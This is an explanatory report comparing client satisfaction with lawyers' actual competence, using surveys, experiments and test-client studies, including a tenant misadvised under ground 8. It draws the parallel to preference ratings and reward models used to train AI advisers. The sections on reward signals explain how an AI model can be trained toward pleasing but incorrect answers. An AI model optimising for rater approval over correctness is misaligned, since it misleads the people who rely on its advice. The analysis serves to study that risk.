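# Client satisfaction, legal competence and the reward signals used to train AI advisers

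## Client satisfaction, legal competence and reward signals

Client satisfaction is how a client rates a lawyer or legal service, overall or on specific aspects such as listening and speed. Legal competence is whether the advice or work was correct, complete and suited to the client's position. Regulators and law firms often collect satisfaction scores because asking a client costs little. Checking competence costs more because another lawyer has to read the file. Developers of AI models also collect ratings, by having people compare or mark a model's answers. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated highly, including on questions about a dismissal, a tenancy or a will. If clients cannot see legal errors, what does a model learn from their ratings?

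### What a client might be rating

The Legal Services Board oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. Its consultation paper *Approaches to quality* (2012) divides the quality of a legal service into technical competence, service competence (client care) and the utility of advice. Sullivan (2011) had used the same headings in *Quality in legal services*, a literature review for the Board, and warned that there was no accepted benchmark for a high-quality legal service.

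Technical quality is another name for legal competence. Manner, which regulators call service quality, is how the adviser treats the client, including listening, warmth, clarity, respect and speed of reply. Usefulness is whether the client can act on the advice. A memo that states the law perfectly is nearly useless if it leaves the client with no idea what to do next.

Outcome, meaning what happened in the client's case, is a separate matter again, and it depends on the facts and the law as well as on the adviser. The Legal Services Consumer Panel's *Consultation response* (2012), written on behalf of people who use lawyers, distinguishes outcome from usefulness because the public interest may call for an outcome the client does not want, such as a conviction. But usefulness proved harder to measure than to define, and the same response mixes the two by using a proxy, the 85% of users who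 were satisfied with the outcome of their advice. By 2021 the regulator's own scheme had moved the same way. The Law Society's *Submission to the Legal Services Board Discussion Paper on Quality Indicators* (2021) responds to a proposal that lists outcomes alongside technical quality and customer service.

An invented case shows why the distinctions matter. Dana loses her job in a country where a claim for unfair dismissal must reach the tribunal within three months. Her adviser sees her the same day, lets her tell the whole story, explains the procedure without jargon and gives her a short list of things to do. But he wrongly tells her that she has six months to file. Dana files in the fifth month, and her former employer pays what she asks because he fears a public hearing and doesn't check whether the claim is late.

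Dana would give this adviser five stars because his manner was excellent, his advice was easy to act on and the outcome was good. But the advice was wrong on the most important point, and following it put her whole claim at risk. Suppose instead that the employer's lawyer had counted the weeks and the tribunal had rejected the claim. Only the outcome would have changed, not the adviser's advice or manner. Dana might then learn of the mistake, or she might blame the tribunal.

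### Why winning is a poor measure

In *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers* (1976), Rosenthal identified five ways people had tried to judge American lawyers. The first two were to look at a lawyer's training and examination results, or at the lawyer's standing in the profession. Neither had a proven link to performance. The third was to look at the results the lawyer achieved for clients, such as cases won. The fourth was to ask whether the lawyer had avoided negligence, but in practice this test caught little beyond glaring omissions, such as missing the deadline to file a lawsuit. The fifth was to have experts list the activities a lawyer carries out for a client and grade each one.

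Rosenthal knew of only two studies that used results as evidence, and one was his own. He interviewed 60 Manhattan residents who had brought injury claims and recovered at least $2,000, and drew up a fact sheet for each claim. Five specialists, some from the claimants' side and some from the insurers', valued each claim without knowing what the claimant had received. In 44 of 57 cases, the client had received less than the panel's average valuation. Although all of these clients had won money, most had probably won too little. The panel's average was only an estimate, but without a benchmark of that kind, the amount a client recovers is weak evidence of the lawyer's competence.

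The other study compared supervised law students in New Mexico with licensed lawyers, all defending people charged with minor crimes. The students handled 132 charges and the lawyers 67, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the groups. With so few charges, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in skill.

Most legal work does not end in a win or loss that can be counted. A lawyer who negotiates a merger has not necessarily failed if it falls through, since walking away may have been the right advice. Rosenthal made the same point about contested divorces and alimony. The Law Society, which represents solicitors and has an interest in how regulators measure them, objects to using success rates even where there is a clear winner. It argues that success in litigation depends on things the lawyer does not control, such as the strength of the client's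 evidence. It also warns that lawyers judged on success rates might turn away difficult cases, which seems a fair concern.

Rosenthal thought the most promising method was expert review, in which practitioners grade advice or case files against set criteria, but he also wanted to include clients' views. He argued that people with no legal training can tell whether a lawyer is responsive, accessible and clear, and that a service that leaves the client dissatisfied is not good enough, however good it looks to an outsider. Manner also affects technical quality, since a lawyer who listens badly will miss facts that the advice depends on. But lawyers with a good manner are not reliably good at the technical work, and Rosenthal was sure that some with "irresistible desk-side manners" were inept at the rest of the job.

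### Legal advice as a credence good

The economists Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after receiving them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts these with search goods, such as clothing, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which the buyer can judge after consuming them.

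The economic literature contains two versions of the idea. In one, buyers can see the outcome but cannot tell whether they got the service they needed. A car owner, for example, knows that the car runs again but not whether it required a new gearbox. In the other, quality is expensive to check even after purchase, as with food sold as organic. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the 1973 argument in terms close to the car example. The problem arises when the seller knows more than the buyer and the same seller both diagnoses the fault and supplies the remedy, because doing both together saves money. The customer can judge afterwards whether the repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

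Legal work is often harder for clients to judge than car repair, because they may not be able to tell whether the work was sufficient either. A driver finds out the next morning that the car will not start, but someone who signs a defective will may never learn of the defect, which the family discovers years later. The Legal Services Consumer Panel holds that consumers sometimes cannot assess technical competence even after the event, and Sullivan concludes from the research that they often mistake incompetent advice for competent advice.

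More experience might correct this, but most people rarely hire a lawyer, and often do so at a bad moment in their lives. Sullivan reports that they tend to assume that all lawyers know enough law, and that quality varies less among lawyers than among builders or restaurants. In the 2016 *Legal services market study* by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, only 22% of the individual consumers surveyed had compared providers.

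Clients also cannot run the same dispute twice. Dana knows what she settled for, but not what would have happened if she had filed in the second month, with a claim that nobody could throw out. She might have asked for more.

Clients can, however, judge an adviser's manner, because they know from the consultation whether the adviser listened. A legal consultation therefore combines an experience good (the adviser's manner) with a credence good (the legal advice), and a single overall rating has to cover both.

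Dulleck and colleagues tested whether reputation can solve the problem in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a high-quality or a low-quality service, but only the seller knew which, and the seller chose what to supply and what to charge. A buyer who needed the high-quality service and received the low-quality one got nothing of value. The market worked much better when the experimenters obliged sellers to supply a sufficient service, a rule economists call liability. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers frequently supplied too little.

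The result suggests that ratings alone may not keep advisers competent, though it does not carry over directly. Buyers in the experiment knew only their own history with a seller, so it did not test pooled public reviews. The sellers also cheated knowingly, whereas Dana's adviser made an honest mistake. That difference matters less for ratings than it may seem, because a client who cannot detect an error will not mark the adviser down for it, whatever the adviser's motives.

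### How ratings train an AI model

After its basic training on text, a language model can write many different answers to the same question. To steer it towards better ones, the developer first collects preference data, meaning records of which answer a person chose from two or more, or how the person rated them. In the simplest set-up, a person reads a question and two answers and picks one. The raters may be paid workers or ordinary users of the product. The record need not include a reason for the choice.

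The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It takes in a question together with an answer and puts out one number, r, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

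Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or roughly 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 out of 100 raters would pick A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the gap enters the formula. No score means "correct", so an answer can score well merely by being more attractive than other wrong answers.

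Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. If 73% of raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. An error that raters cannot see does not affect the score.

In the last stage, the AI model answers a large number of questions. The reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so no person needs to read them, and training shifts the AI model towards answers with higher predicted scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model's score is the reward signal, the general term for whatever number training pushes an AI model to increase. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the AI model directly on the recorded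 choices, but their calculations are still based on the Bradley-Terry formula. Public leaderboards also use the formula to turn visitors' votes between answers from two unnamed models into one score per model.

Unlike a client, a paid rater has no case at stake, never learns of an outcome, and may spend only a few minutes on a page of text. But the rater sees two answers side by side, which Dana never did. If one answer gives her three months and the other six, an attentive rater knows that at least one is wrong and can look up the rule. The parallel with client satisfaction cannot show whether raters do this often enough to matter, so answering that requires evidence about raters themselves.

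### Other reward signals in use in 2026

Human ratings are only one of the reward signals that developers use in 2026, and in some subjects they are no longer the main one. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on automatic checks. Software compares a final answer with the known solution, runs the model's code against tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker, and the reward depends on the result rather than on anyone's impression of the answer. Some parts of legal advice can be checked this way. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, or count the days to a deadline once somebody has established which deadline applies, but it cannot confirm that Dana ought to settle.

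Rubrics cover some of what automatic checks miss. A rubric is a list of criteria that experts write for a particular question. One for Dana's question might award points for stating the three-month limit and for asking when the dismissal took effect. Developers also use AI graders, models that score another model's answers, sometimes against a rubric and sometimes against general written principles. An AI grader can read far more answers than any panel of lawyers, but it also makes mistakes, and if its developer trained it to agree with human raters, it may well have picked up their blind spots.

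Developers often use several of these signals to train one model and seldom publish the proportions, so outsiders have a hard time telling how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from human ratings.

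## What shapes a client's opinion of a lawyer

Researchers studied what shapes clients' opinions of lawyers long before anyone rated an AI model's answers. Most asked clients about lawyers they had used, or read clients' online reviews. These clients had real cases and paid real fees, but nobody checked the legal work, so the studies show what clients notice and not whether they judged the work correctly. A few researchers instead ran experiments in which they decided beforehand whether the advice would be good or bad, then tested whether people could tell the difference, but the participants usually had no case of their own.

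### What clients write and say

The largest collection of client opinion comes from Avvo, an American website where clients rate and review lawyers. Avvo gave the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System, a research centre at the University of Denver, all 669,255 reviews from its first ten years, 2007 to 2017. *Think Like a Client* (Cornett, 2019) drew its sample from the 253,870 reviews that were written by registered users and were longer than a few characters. Two researchers read the 2,232 sampled reviews, which covered all 20 of the site's practice areas, and tagged each with any of 124 labels that applied, such as prompt replies, honesty or knowledge of the law.

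Cornett sorted the common labels under five headings: communication, demeanour, business (cost, value and results), lawyering and tenacity. Each of these labels appeared in at least 5% of the sampled reviews, and some in more than a quarter. Lawyering includes knowledge of the law, the quality of the advice and performance in court, so clients do write about competence. Cornett did not publish a ranking of the labels, reasoning that how often clients mention something may not reflect how much it matters to them. Citing the study as proof that clients value a lawyer's manner above legal competence therefore goes further than Cornett did.

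Many reviewers called their lawyer professional without saying what the lawyer had done. They were much more specific about replies, because a client knows whether the lawyer rang back on New Year's Day. Slow or missing replies also drew a relatively large number of complaints. Most clients never get to compare two lawyers on the same problem, but one reviewer reported what looks like a legal failing after a second lawyer achieved in one court session what the first had said was legally impossible.

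The reviews are also overwhelmingly favourable, with an average rating on the site of 4.67 out of 5 and about 92% of ratings at 3 or higher. Reviewers choose to post, and Cornett warns that they probably don't represent clients in general. This is a smaller problem for a study of what clients praise than for someone using the ratings to choose a lawyer. Because so many scores are near the top, the ratings do little to distinguish an excellent lawyer from an adequate one, even on matters that clients can judge.

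Group discussions rely less on people who chose to write, but they involve far fewer people. *Quality in Legal Services* (Vanilla Research, 2010) covers ten discussions held in England and Wales in the summer of 2010 for the Legal Services Consumer Panel. The 66 participants had used a lawyer in the past two years or expected to within twelve months, mainly to buy a home, make a will or get divorced. Their descriptions of a good solicitor had six themes. Four concerned service: empathy, efficient handling, clear explanations and a professional appearance. The other two were results and the active use of legal knowledge.

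Participants mentioned knowledge less often than the other themes. When they did, they mostly meant that a solicitor should ask questions, suggest alternatives or challenge the client's assumptions. They rarely asked for someone who knew more law. Empathy came up early in most groups, and participants readily gave examples, such as a solicitor who checked emails while the client was talking.

A decade later, the Legal Services Board got similar answers in its *Quality Indicators in Legal Services* (2021). For that report, 69 members of the public took part in a two-week online exercise that included finding a lawyer for a fictional problem. The trade site Today's Wills and Probate reported the main findings in *LSB's consumer research identifies customer experience is most important*. Good rapport with the adviser often mattered more to participants than accessibility or speed. They also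 expected to rely on rapport more in real life, when they would be anxious and in a hurry. Some took technical skill for granted, while others wanted to know more about a lawyer's qualifications and experience.

Complaints follow the same pattern as praise. According to *Quality of the legal profession*, a literature review for the Board, dissatisfied clients mention poor advice far less often than delay or poor communication. Most of the advice may have been sound, or much of it may have been poor and the clients had no way of knowing. Only someone able to assess the advice itself could tell which.

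### Why clients say so little about the law

When clients are asked what makes a good lawyer, they probably leave out competence because they assume that all lawyers know enough law, not because they care more about being treated nicely than about getting the law right. Vanilla Research's participants thought that the qualifying exams guaranteed this knowledge. "A solicitor has to know the law surely?" one of them asked. Many also thought that the law was black and white, at least for wills and house purchases, so any solicitor would give the same answer.

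Similarly, an airline passenger who complains about the legroom and doesn't mention the pilot still cares about safety. In a survey of 1,005 adults for the Legal Services Board's *Ongoing Competence in Legal Services* (2021), 88% believed that airline pilots face regular checks on their competence, compared with 74% for doctors and 55% for lawyers. Another 30% were unsure whether lawyers do. Yet 95% thought that lawyers should have to show throughout their careers that they are still competent.

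The Board's researchers also had 23 people spend four weeks learning how regulators check lawyers' competence. The panellists were surprised by how few checks are compulsory once a lawyer has qualified, and by the end they all agreed that the arrangements did not give them enough confidence. In the survey, 79% of respondents wanted more specific rules after watching a short video on the current system and the arguments for and against changing it.

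The panellists were not typical clients. Most had taken part in the Board's earlier research, and eight came from other regulated professions, such as nursing and accountancy. The video also told survey respondents about gaps they might never have thought of. But people who did not care about competence would hardly have reacted like this, so counting how often clients mention competence will understate how much they want it.

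Clients may want correct advice and still find it hard to recognise. The panellists said they would go by recommendations, online reviews and their gut feeling on meeting the lawyer. They saw the problem with this, since a friend who recommends a solicitor is usually no better placed to judge the law. One pointed out that charisma has no objective link to competence. The panellists thought client feedback could help regulators assess soft skills, but that feedback alone was much less useful for assessing competence. Legal Futures' *Call for impartial websites on quality of lawyers' services* quotes the Legal Services Consumer Panel's description of longevity, customer service and website design as "unreliable proxies" for quality.

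Vanilla Research watched people use such proxies. It showed each group four invented firms, each with a photograph of its offices and a typical fee for handling a house purchase, ranging from £150 to £800. The most popular was a local firm that had three partners and respectable high-street offices and charged £500. Participants suspected the cheaper firms were skimping somewhere, and they thought the £800 firm was charging for its smart building. When the researchers suggested that the higher fee might buy better legal advice, people often asked how the firm could prove it.

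Participants who had been through a divorce or separation were an exception, as they felt more able to tell good advice from bad. Some had changed solicitor partway through because they thought the advice was poor. They were more likely to have read up on the law, to have a sense of what a normal settlement looked like and to know other people who had divorced. Vanilla Research could not tell whether they had judged correctly. A husband who is sure he deserves the house may mistake sound advice for weak advice. Even so, clients' confidence in their own judgement seems to vary with the type of case, and their accuracy may too.

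### Asking about competence separately

One possible remedy is to ask clients about legal competence separately instead of relying on a single overall rating. In *The attorney/client relationship*, a University of Montana master's thesis, Hill (1993) did this with 126 recent clients in a small city in the north-western United States. She picked every fifth case from a county list, found addresses for 150 of the 400 people named, and received 64 completed questionnaires. She recruited the other 62 clients through college classrooms and campus offices. The clients rated, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with the result, with the lawyer overall, and with the lawyer's legal competence and communication.

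Clients rated legal competence highest, with an average of 3.77, compared with 3.43 for communication and 3.37 for the result. Competence was also the quality they were least able to check, so they may have assumed that lawyers know the law.

The correlations are more informative. A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they have a perfect one, rising and falling together.

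| Satisfaction with | Legal competence | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer overall | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Legal competence | | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Communication | | | 0.47 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two ratings have in common. The overall rating shares about 74% of its variation with legal competence and with communication each, but only about 34% with the result.

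These clients rated legal competence by their own impression, and that impression was closely tied to how well the lawyer communicated. It was even tied to composure (correlation 0.62), which Hill measured with questions about things like eye contact, posture and speaking speed. The equal weight clients appeared to give to law and manner may therefore reflect a halo effect, in which a general liking for someone raises their marks on every question. If so, adding a question about competence to a client survey mostly produces a second measure of how much the client liked the lawyer.

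Hill's survey can't establish her conclusion that satisfaction with communication directly affects satisfaction with legal competence. The correlations would look much the same if lawyers who know the law also tend to explain it well, and there is some reason to think they might. Hill recounts another of Rosenthal's findings about injury claims, that clients who took an active part and pressed their lawyers for attention got better results. A lawyer whose manner encourages that may be a better lawyer, in which case clients who reward the manner are partly rewarding competence.

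In her pilot interviews, however, three clients began to doubt their lawyers' legal ability as they grew unhappy with how the lawyers communicated. Three people are very few, but their opinion of the lawyers' communication seems to have come first. Hill cites Buller and Buller (1987), who found the same association among patients, whose ratings of how a doctor communicated were closely related to their ratings of the medical care.

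The survey probably missed some of the angriest clients. Hill telephoned people who had not replied, and one reason they gave for refusing was that they wanted nothing to do with lawyers ever again.

### Fair treatment and the result

Among Hill's clients, opinions of the lawyer were tied more closely to communication than to the result. But Vanilla Research found that, looking back, people who had bought a house or divorced often judged the whole experience by how it ended. Getting the keys on the promised day made up for a good deal of earlier neglect. The difference may come from the kind of case, since a house buyer can easily see whether the purchase went through on time. Hill's clients had mostly been involved in family disputes, injury and employment claims or criminal cases, where it is harder to say what a good result would have been.

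Research on procedural justice adds a factor that the result and the lawyer's charm don't fully explain. Procedural justice is how fairly people think an authority reached its decision, while distributive justice is whether they think the decision itself was deserved. A man who gets two years in prison may dislike the sentence but still feel that the court heard him out (procedural justice) or that two years was about right (distributive justice).

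*Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988) found that defendants' sense of a fair process and of a deserved outcome each contributed to their satisfaction, even after accounting for how favourable the result was. Much of the early evidence on fairness had come from college students in laboratories or from people with little at stake, and sceptics doubted that fairness would matter much in a serious case. The 1988 study used interviews with 411 people charged with felonies in three American cities, each interviewed soon after arrest and again once the case was over. The data came from an earlier study, apparently the one Casper describes in *Having Their Day in Court*, which began with 812 men and reached 628 of them a second time.

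Even people facing prison did not judge their experience by the sentence alone. This is only indirect evidence about how clients judge lawyers, because the defendants were judging a process that also involved police, prosecutors and judges. But most of the convictions came from guilty pleas, so for many of these men the process probably consisted mainly of what their lawyer told them and negotiated for them.

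The effect may also vary by setting. A study of 483 litigants, listed in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), argues that the link between fair treatment and trust in judges depends on factors such as how much the outcome matters to the litigant and whether they have been to court before.

Clients are right to value fair treatment for its own sake. But Dana would probably have called the process fair too, even though her adviser gave her the wrong deadline.

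### Four taped interviews

A client survey can't establish whether the lawyers whom clients call competent are competent. Feldman and Wilson (1981), in *Value of Interpersonal Skills in Lawyering*, avoided this problem by taping four versions of a simulated interview between a lawyer and a client. The versions combined high or low legal competence with high or low relational skill, which is roughly what this report calls manner. According to Hill, the lawyer with high relational skill did things like shake the client's hand, use first names, lean forward and listen actively. The lawyer with low relational skill was cold, distant and condescending.

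The tapes were watched by 93 people, or about 23 per version if each person saw one and the groups were equal. They filled in a questionnaire with 17 measures, including how expert and trustworthy the lawyer seemed and whether they would recommend him. They rated the lawyer who was pleasant and good at the law as the most expert, the most trustworthy and the most likely to satisfy the client. The pleasant lawyer who was bad at the law came second on 16 of the 17 measures, ahead of the unpleasant lawyer who was good at it.

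Feldman and Wilson concluded that relational skill contributes more than legal competence to a client's opinion of a lawyer. It is easy to read too much into this result. When both lawyers had a good manner, viewers thought more highly of the one who knew the law, so they must have noticed something about the better legal work.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the places are. The scores below are invented, use a scale from 1 to 7, and produce the same order in both columns.

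| Lawyer on the tape | Close scores | Distant scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good law, good manner | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Poor law, good manner | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Good law, poor manner | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Poor law, poor manner | 4.1 | 2.0 |

In the column of close scores, good law adds 0.9 points and good manner adds 1.0, so the two matter almost equally. In the column of distant scores, good law adds 0.2 points and good manner adds 3.8, so competence barely matters. Coming second on 16 of the 17 measures doesn't show which column is nearer the truth. The same people filled in all the measures after watching the same tape. If their answers were correlated, as those of Hill's clients were, 16 second places are much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be.

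The comparison also depends on how strongly the experimenters varied each quality. Clients easily notice when a lawyer is cold and condescending, but a lawyer who misstates a rule may sound convincing to someone who has never heard of it. The order might well have been reversed if the expert had been only slightly brusque and the friendly lawyer had confused the client's case with somebody else's. We have no natural unit for comparing the size of the difference in manner with the size of the difference in legal competence. The experiment therefore shows that a pleasant manner can outweigh a real deficit in competence, at least with these tapes, but not that manner generally matters more.

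The viewers were students, Hill says, not clients. They had nothing to lose, and in that respect they were more like the paid raters of AI answers than like clients. A real client deals with a lawyer for months, pays the bills and learns how the case ended, any of which might change a first opinion. But a real client is also often frightened, and may value warmth more than a viewer does.

In 1993 Hill knew of no study other than Feldman and Wilson's that had manipulated these factors directly. One small experiment is limited evidence, but its result agrees with Hill's survey, which has different weaknesses. The survey used real clients whose lawyers' competence was unknown, while the experiment used lawyers of known competence but no clients.

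### When good advice comes first

Financial advice poses the same difficulty for clients, and an experiment in that field shows another way for an adviser to win trust. In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) gave participants advice from two advisers on four topics: debt, diversification, fees and consolidating accounts. On each topic one adviser gave good advice and the other gave bad advice, and an adviser could be right on some topics and wrong on others. Participants had a financial incentive to choose well. The researchers varied the order of the topics and of the good and bad advice to see whether an adviser's early answers affected how people treated the later ones.

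People more often followed an adviser who gave good advice before bad. Agnew and colleagues also showed that an adviser can manipulate clients' opinions with a simple strategy, which depends on the quality of the advice and on the difficulty and order of the topics. An adviser could first correctly answer an easy question, where the client can see that the answer is right, and then use the trust this earns on a harder question that the client can't judge. The University of Sydney's *First impressions matter forming trust in financial advisers* (2016) reports that Susan Thorp, one of the researchers, thought this called for higher standards for financial advisers and stricter enforcement.

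Feldman and Wilson's viewers were won over by the taped lawyers' warmth, which has no necessary connection with being right. People in the financial experiment, by contrast, responded sensibly to good advice but later gave the advisers too much credit for it. They would have done better to judge each piece of advice separately, if they could. They also used professional credentials to guide their choices, much as Vanilla Research's groups relied on a solicitor's being qualified.

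In a follow-up, Agnew and colleagues found that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, strengthens the effect of a first impression and can change how much clients will pay an adviser. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people have limited memory and treat an unclear signal as confirming their opinion.

Clients find much of a lawyer's advice hard to judge. Suppose Dana's adviser had begun by correctly explaining a contract clause that she had already looked up. She would have had good reason to trust him, and even less reason to check when he then told her she had six months to file.

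## Client opinion compared with expert review of the advice

Two English studies come closer to comparing clients' opinions with the quality of real advice than Hill's survey or Feldman and Wilson's tapes do. In each, people took a problem to working advisers and gave their opinion of the service, and practitioners then graded the advice or the finished document. Neither team published a client-by-client comparison, so the evidence consists of totals for each group and a few detailed cases.

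### Test clients and specialist reviewers

The Legal Services Commission, which ran legal aid in England and Wales, wanted to know whether advisers sent people elsewhere when a problem lay outside their field. For *An Anatomy of Access*, Moorhead and Sherr (2002) used test clients, who were people trained to pose as clients with a prepared problem, as they had in an earlier legal aid pilot. Each test client went to a solicitors' firm or non-profit agency that held the Commission's specialist quality mark in a different area of law from the client's problem.

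The test clients' problems concerned debt, housing and a child's schooling. Experienced practitioners helped design them, and the researchers used real case files to keep them realistic. Right after each visit, the test client wrote an account of the advice and filled in a form that included questions about the adviser's manner and the clarity of the advice. Practitioners with current experience of that kind of work later read the accounts and graded the advice.

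Most visits produced no advice to grade. Many firms told the test client at first contact that they did not handle such cases and named another provider, which was often the right thing to do.

| Group of visits | Number | Opinions and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged | 294 | |
| Test client spoke to someone | 277 | |
| Led to an interview | 95 | 70 test clients felt they had clear advice on how to proceed; 84 found the adviser's manner very or fairly helpful |
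| Advice with no pointer to another provider, graded by experts | 50 | 35 inadequate or poor on completeness and accuracy; 20 with a plan of action likely to damage the client |

In 95 interviews, 74% of test clients felt clearly advised and 88% found the adviser helpful. Advice was inadequate or poor in 70%, and the plan damaging in 40%, of only 50 cases in which the adviser took on an unfamiliar problem without suggesting anyone else. Those cases exclude many advisers who knew their limits. About 7% of all contacts resulted in damaging advice.

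Sullivan compares the 74% with the experts' grades and concludes that the problem with technical quality may be greater than consumers can identify. That seems fair, but she describes the 40% as a share of everyone offered advice, although the experts graded only the 50 cases.

Moorhead and Sherr did not calculate a correlation between the clients' opinions and the experts' grades, but their totals can be used to work out the minimum number of clients who were satisfied despite bad advice. The experts graded the advice given to 35 of the 95 test clients as inadequate or poor. Only 25 test clients said they had not received clear advice, so even if all 25 were among those 35, the other ten felt clearly advised. Only 11 test clients found the adviser unhelpful, so at least nine of the 20 who received a damaging plan found the adviser very or fairly helpful. The true numbers are probably higher,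 because Moorhead and Sherr, who had the individual reports, say that most of their test clients thought they had received adequate advice when they had not.

It would be a mistake to read the test clients' answers as a measure of legal competence, though the answers were not necessarily wrong. Moorhead and Sherr had told the clients to disregard the legal advice when they rated the adviser's manner, and clear advice can still be wrong. The clients were willing to criticise, since only 22 of the 95 thought the adviser had dealt with the whole problem.

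### The tenant whose benefit was late

In the housing problem, a single mother on income support rents a one-bedroom flat from a private landlord. She is three months into a six-month tenancy and has paid no rent, because the council has not decided the housing benefit claim she made when she moved in. Two days ago the landlord rang to say he had waited long enough and wanted her out, perhaps by the weekend. She wants to know whether he can evict her and what she can do about the benefit.

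On one visit the adviser told her, correctly, that the landlord would need a court order. The adviser also asked her to bring in her benefit papers and offered to represent her in court. All of this was incomplete but harmless. Then the adviser told her she could put her point of view in court, "to which the judge would be sympathetic".

A tenant would have several reasons to like this adviser. She arrives afraid of losing her home within days and leaves with an ally and the impression that she will probably be able to stay. The prediction also fits her sense of fairness, since she claimed on time, kept her receipts and owes money only because the council is slow. Moorhead and Sherr suspected that advisers who misstated the law were often relying on a similar sense of fairness. The adviser also started with a correct statement, which is how advisers won trust in Agnew and colleagues' experiment.

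Under ground 8 of the Housing Act 1988, however, a landlord who had served the correct notice could ask for the flat back once the tenant owed two months' rent. During a fixed term, the tenancy agreement also had to allow it. If she still owed that much at the hearing, the judge had to make a possession order, whatever the reason for the arrears. The expert who reviewed the visit pointed this out and feared that the tenant would underestimate the danger and see no need for further advice.

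Nothing in the interview would have revealed the mistake. Even a tenant who later read about evictions might have missed it, because the Act has two other grounds for rent arrears, under which the judge decides what is reasonable. The housing charity Shelter explains in *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions* (2026) that those grounds allow the court to consider the tenant's health, household and willingness to repay. The adviser's statement was plausible for the other two grounds but wrong for ground 8, which a landlord owed three months' rent had good reason to use.

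The tenant would probably have felt reassured, gone home and waited. Her best defence was to get the benefit paid before any hearing, because ground 8 no longer applied if the arrears had fallen below two months' rent by then. The council was supposed to decide claims within 14 days, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that. A letter threatening judicial review (a court challenge to the way a public body has acted) might have sped up the decision. Test clients were sure in only nine of the 34 housing interviews that the adviser had explained how to get the claim decided, but in only two did they say that the adviser had misunderstood their priorities.

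The expert's view that the judge had no discretion needs some qualification. *District Judge Neil Hickman examines the case for adjourning ground 8 claims* describes how some courts briefly postponed these cases so that the council could decide the benefit claim. The Court of Appeal ruled this out in December 2004, two years after the study, in North British Housing Association v Matthews. It accepted that a judge might postpone a case if the tenant was robbed of the rent money on the way to court, but held that delays by the benefit office were too common to count as exceptional.

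Moorhead and Sherr noted on the housing form that a tenant in 2002 could ask for a postponement while she challenged the council by judicial review, so she might have gained some time. But someone would have had to start that challenge, and an adviser who told her to count on the judge's sympathy gave her no reason to start one.

Parliament has since moved the law closer to what the adviser said. For private tenants who receive notice on or after 1 May 2026, ground 8 requires three months' arrears and four weeks' notice. The court must also ignore rent that is unpaid only because the tenant is still waiting for an award of universal credit, which has largely replaced housing benefit for working-age people. Shelter thinks this may protect only tenants whose claim already has a decision, which would leave out a tenant like this one. The adviser's reassurance would have sounded equally comforting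 in 2002, 2005 and 2026, although the law changed twice in that time.

### When clients noticed bad advice

Clients were not always pleased by wrong advice. On another housing visit the adviser described the law more accurately, warning that it was hard to put off an eviction for arrears, but also blamed the tenant for not chasing the council sooner. The expert thought the tenant would conclude that nothing could be done. Moorhead and Sherr found this defeatism fairly often. They suggest that it spares advisers from taking on a dispute in which they might look incompetent. When advisers misstated the law, however, they tended to make the client's position sound safer than it was.

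The client and the expert agreed about one of the visits on schooling. The test client played the mother of a seven-year-old who might be dyslexic. She wanted to know how to get a statement of special educational needs, an official document setting out the help a child should receive. The adviser was "very pleasant" but kept telling her to talk to the school. The mother said three times that she wanted to know where she stood, and she left feeling powerless.

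The expert called the advice "hopeless" and "positively dangerous". The mother could have asked the education authority directly for an assessment, and could have appealed if it refused. But she didn't need to know any of this to be dissatisfied, because the adviser had not answered her question.

After a different visit, the test client wrote that they had been treated with "respect, empathy and professionalism". The expert wrote that the adviser knew some law but had given the wrong advice. The expert added that this was possibly more damaging, because a client whose adviser seems knowledgeable will probably not go elsewhere.

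Clients could also be unhappy with sound advice. One test client listened to an adviser read out the rules on assessing children from a file and found the advice confusing and disjointed. The expert was broadly satisfied with it, although the adviser had mixed up two time limits. Moorhead and Sherr noticed that clients generally disliked having advice read out in this way, even though the content was more accurate. The clients' objection was reasonable, because these advisers often failed to explain how the rules applied to the client's situation.

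Moorhead and Sherr chose these visits as illustrations, so the visits don't show how common each pattern is. They suggest that a client can notice when an adviser fails to answer a question, but will find it much harder to notice a wrong answer.

### Wills that satisfied their buyers

The second study, IFF Research's *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services* (2011), used people who were buying a will for themselves, rather than test clients with no real home or child at stake. The market research firm recruited 102 people who were thinking of making a will and paid them to take part. They used a solicitor, a specialist will-writing company, a bank or membership body such as a trade union, or a do-it-yourself pack or website. Each person completed a detailed questionnaire about their family, property and wishes so that experts could tell whether the will suited them.

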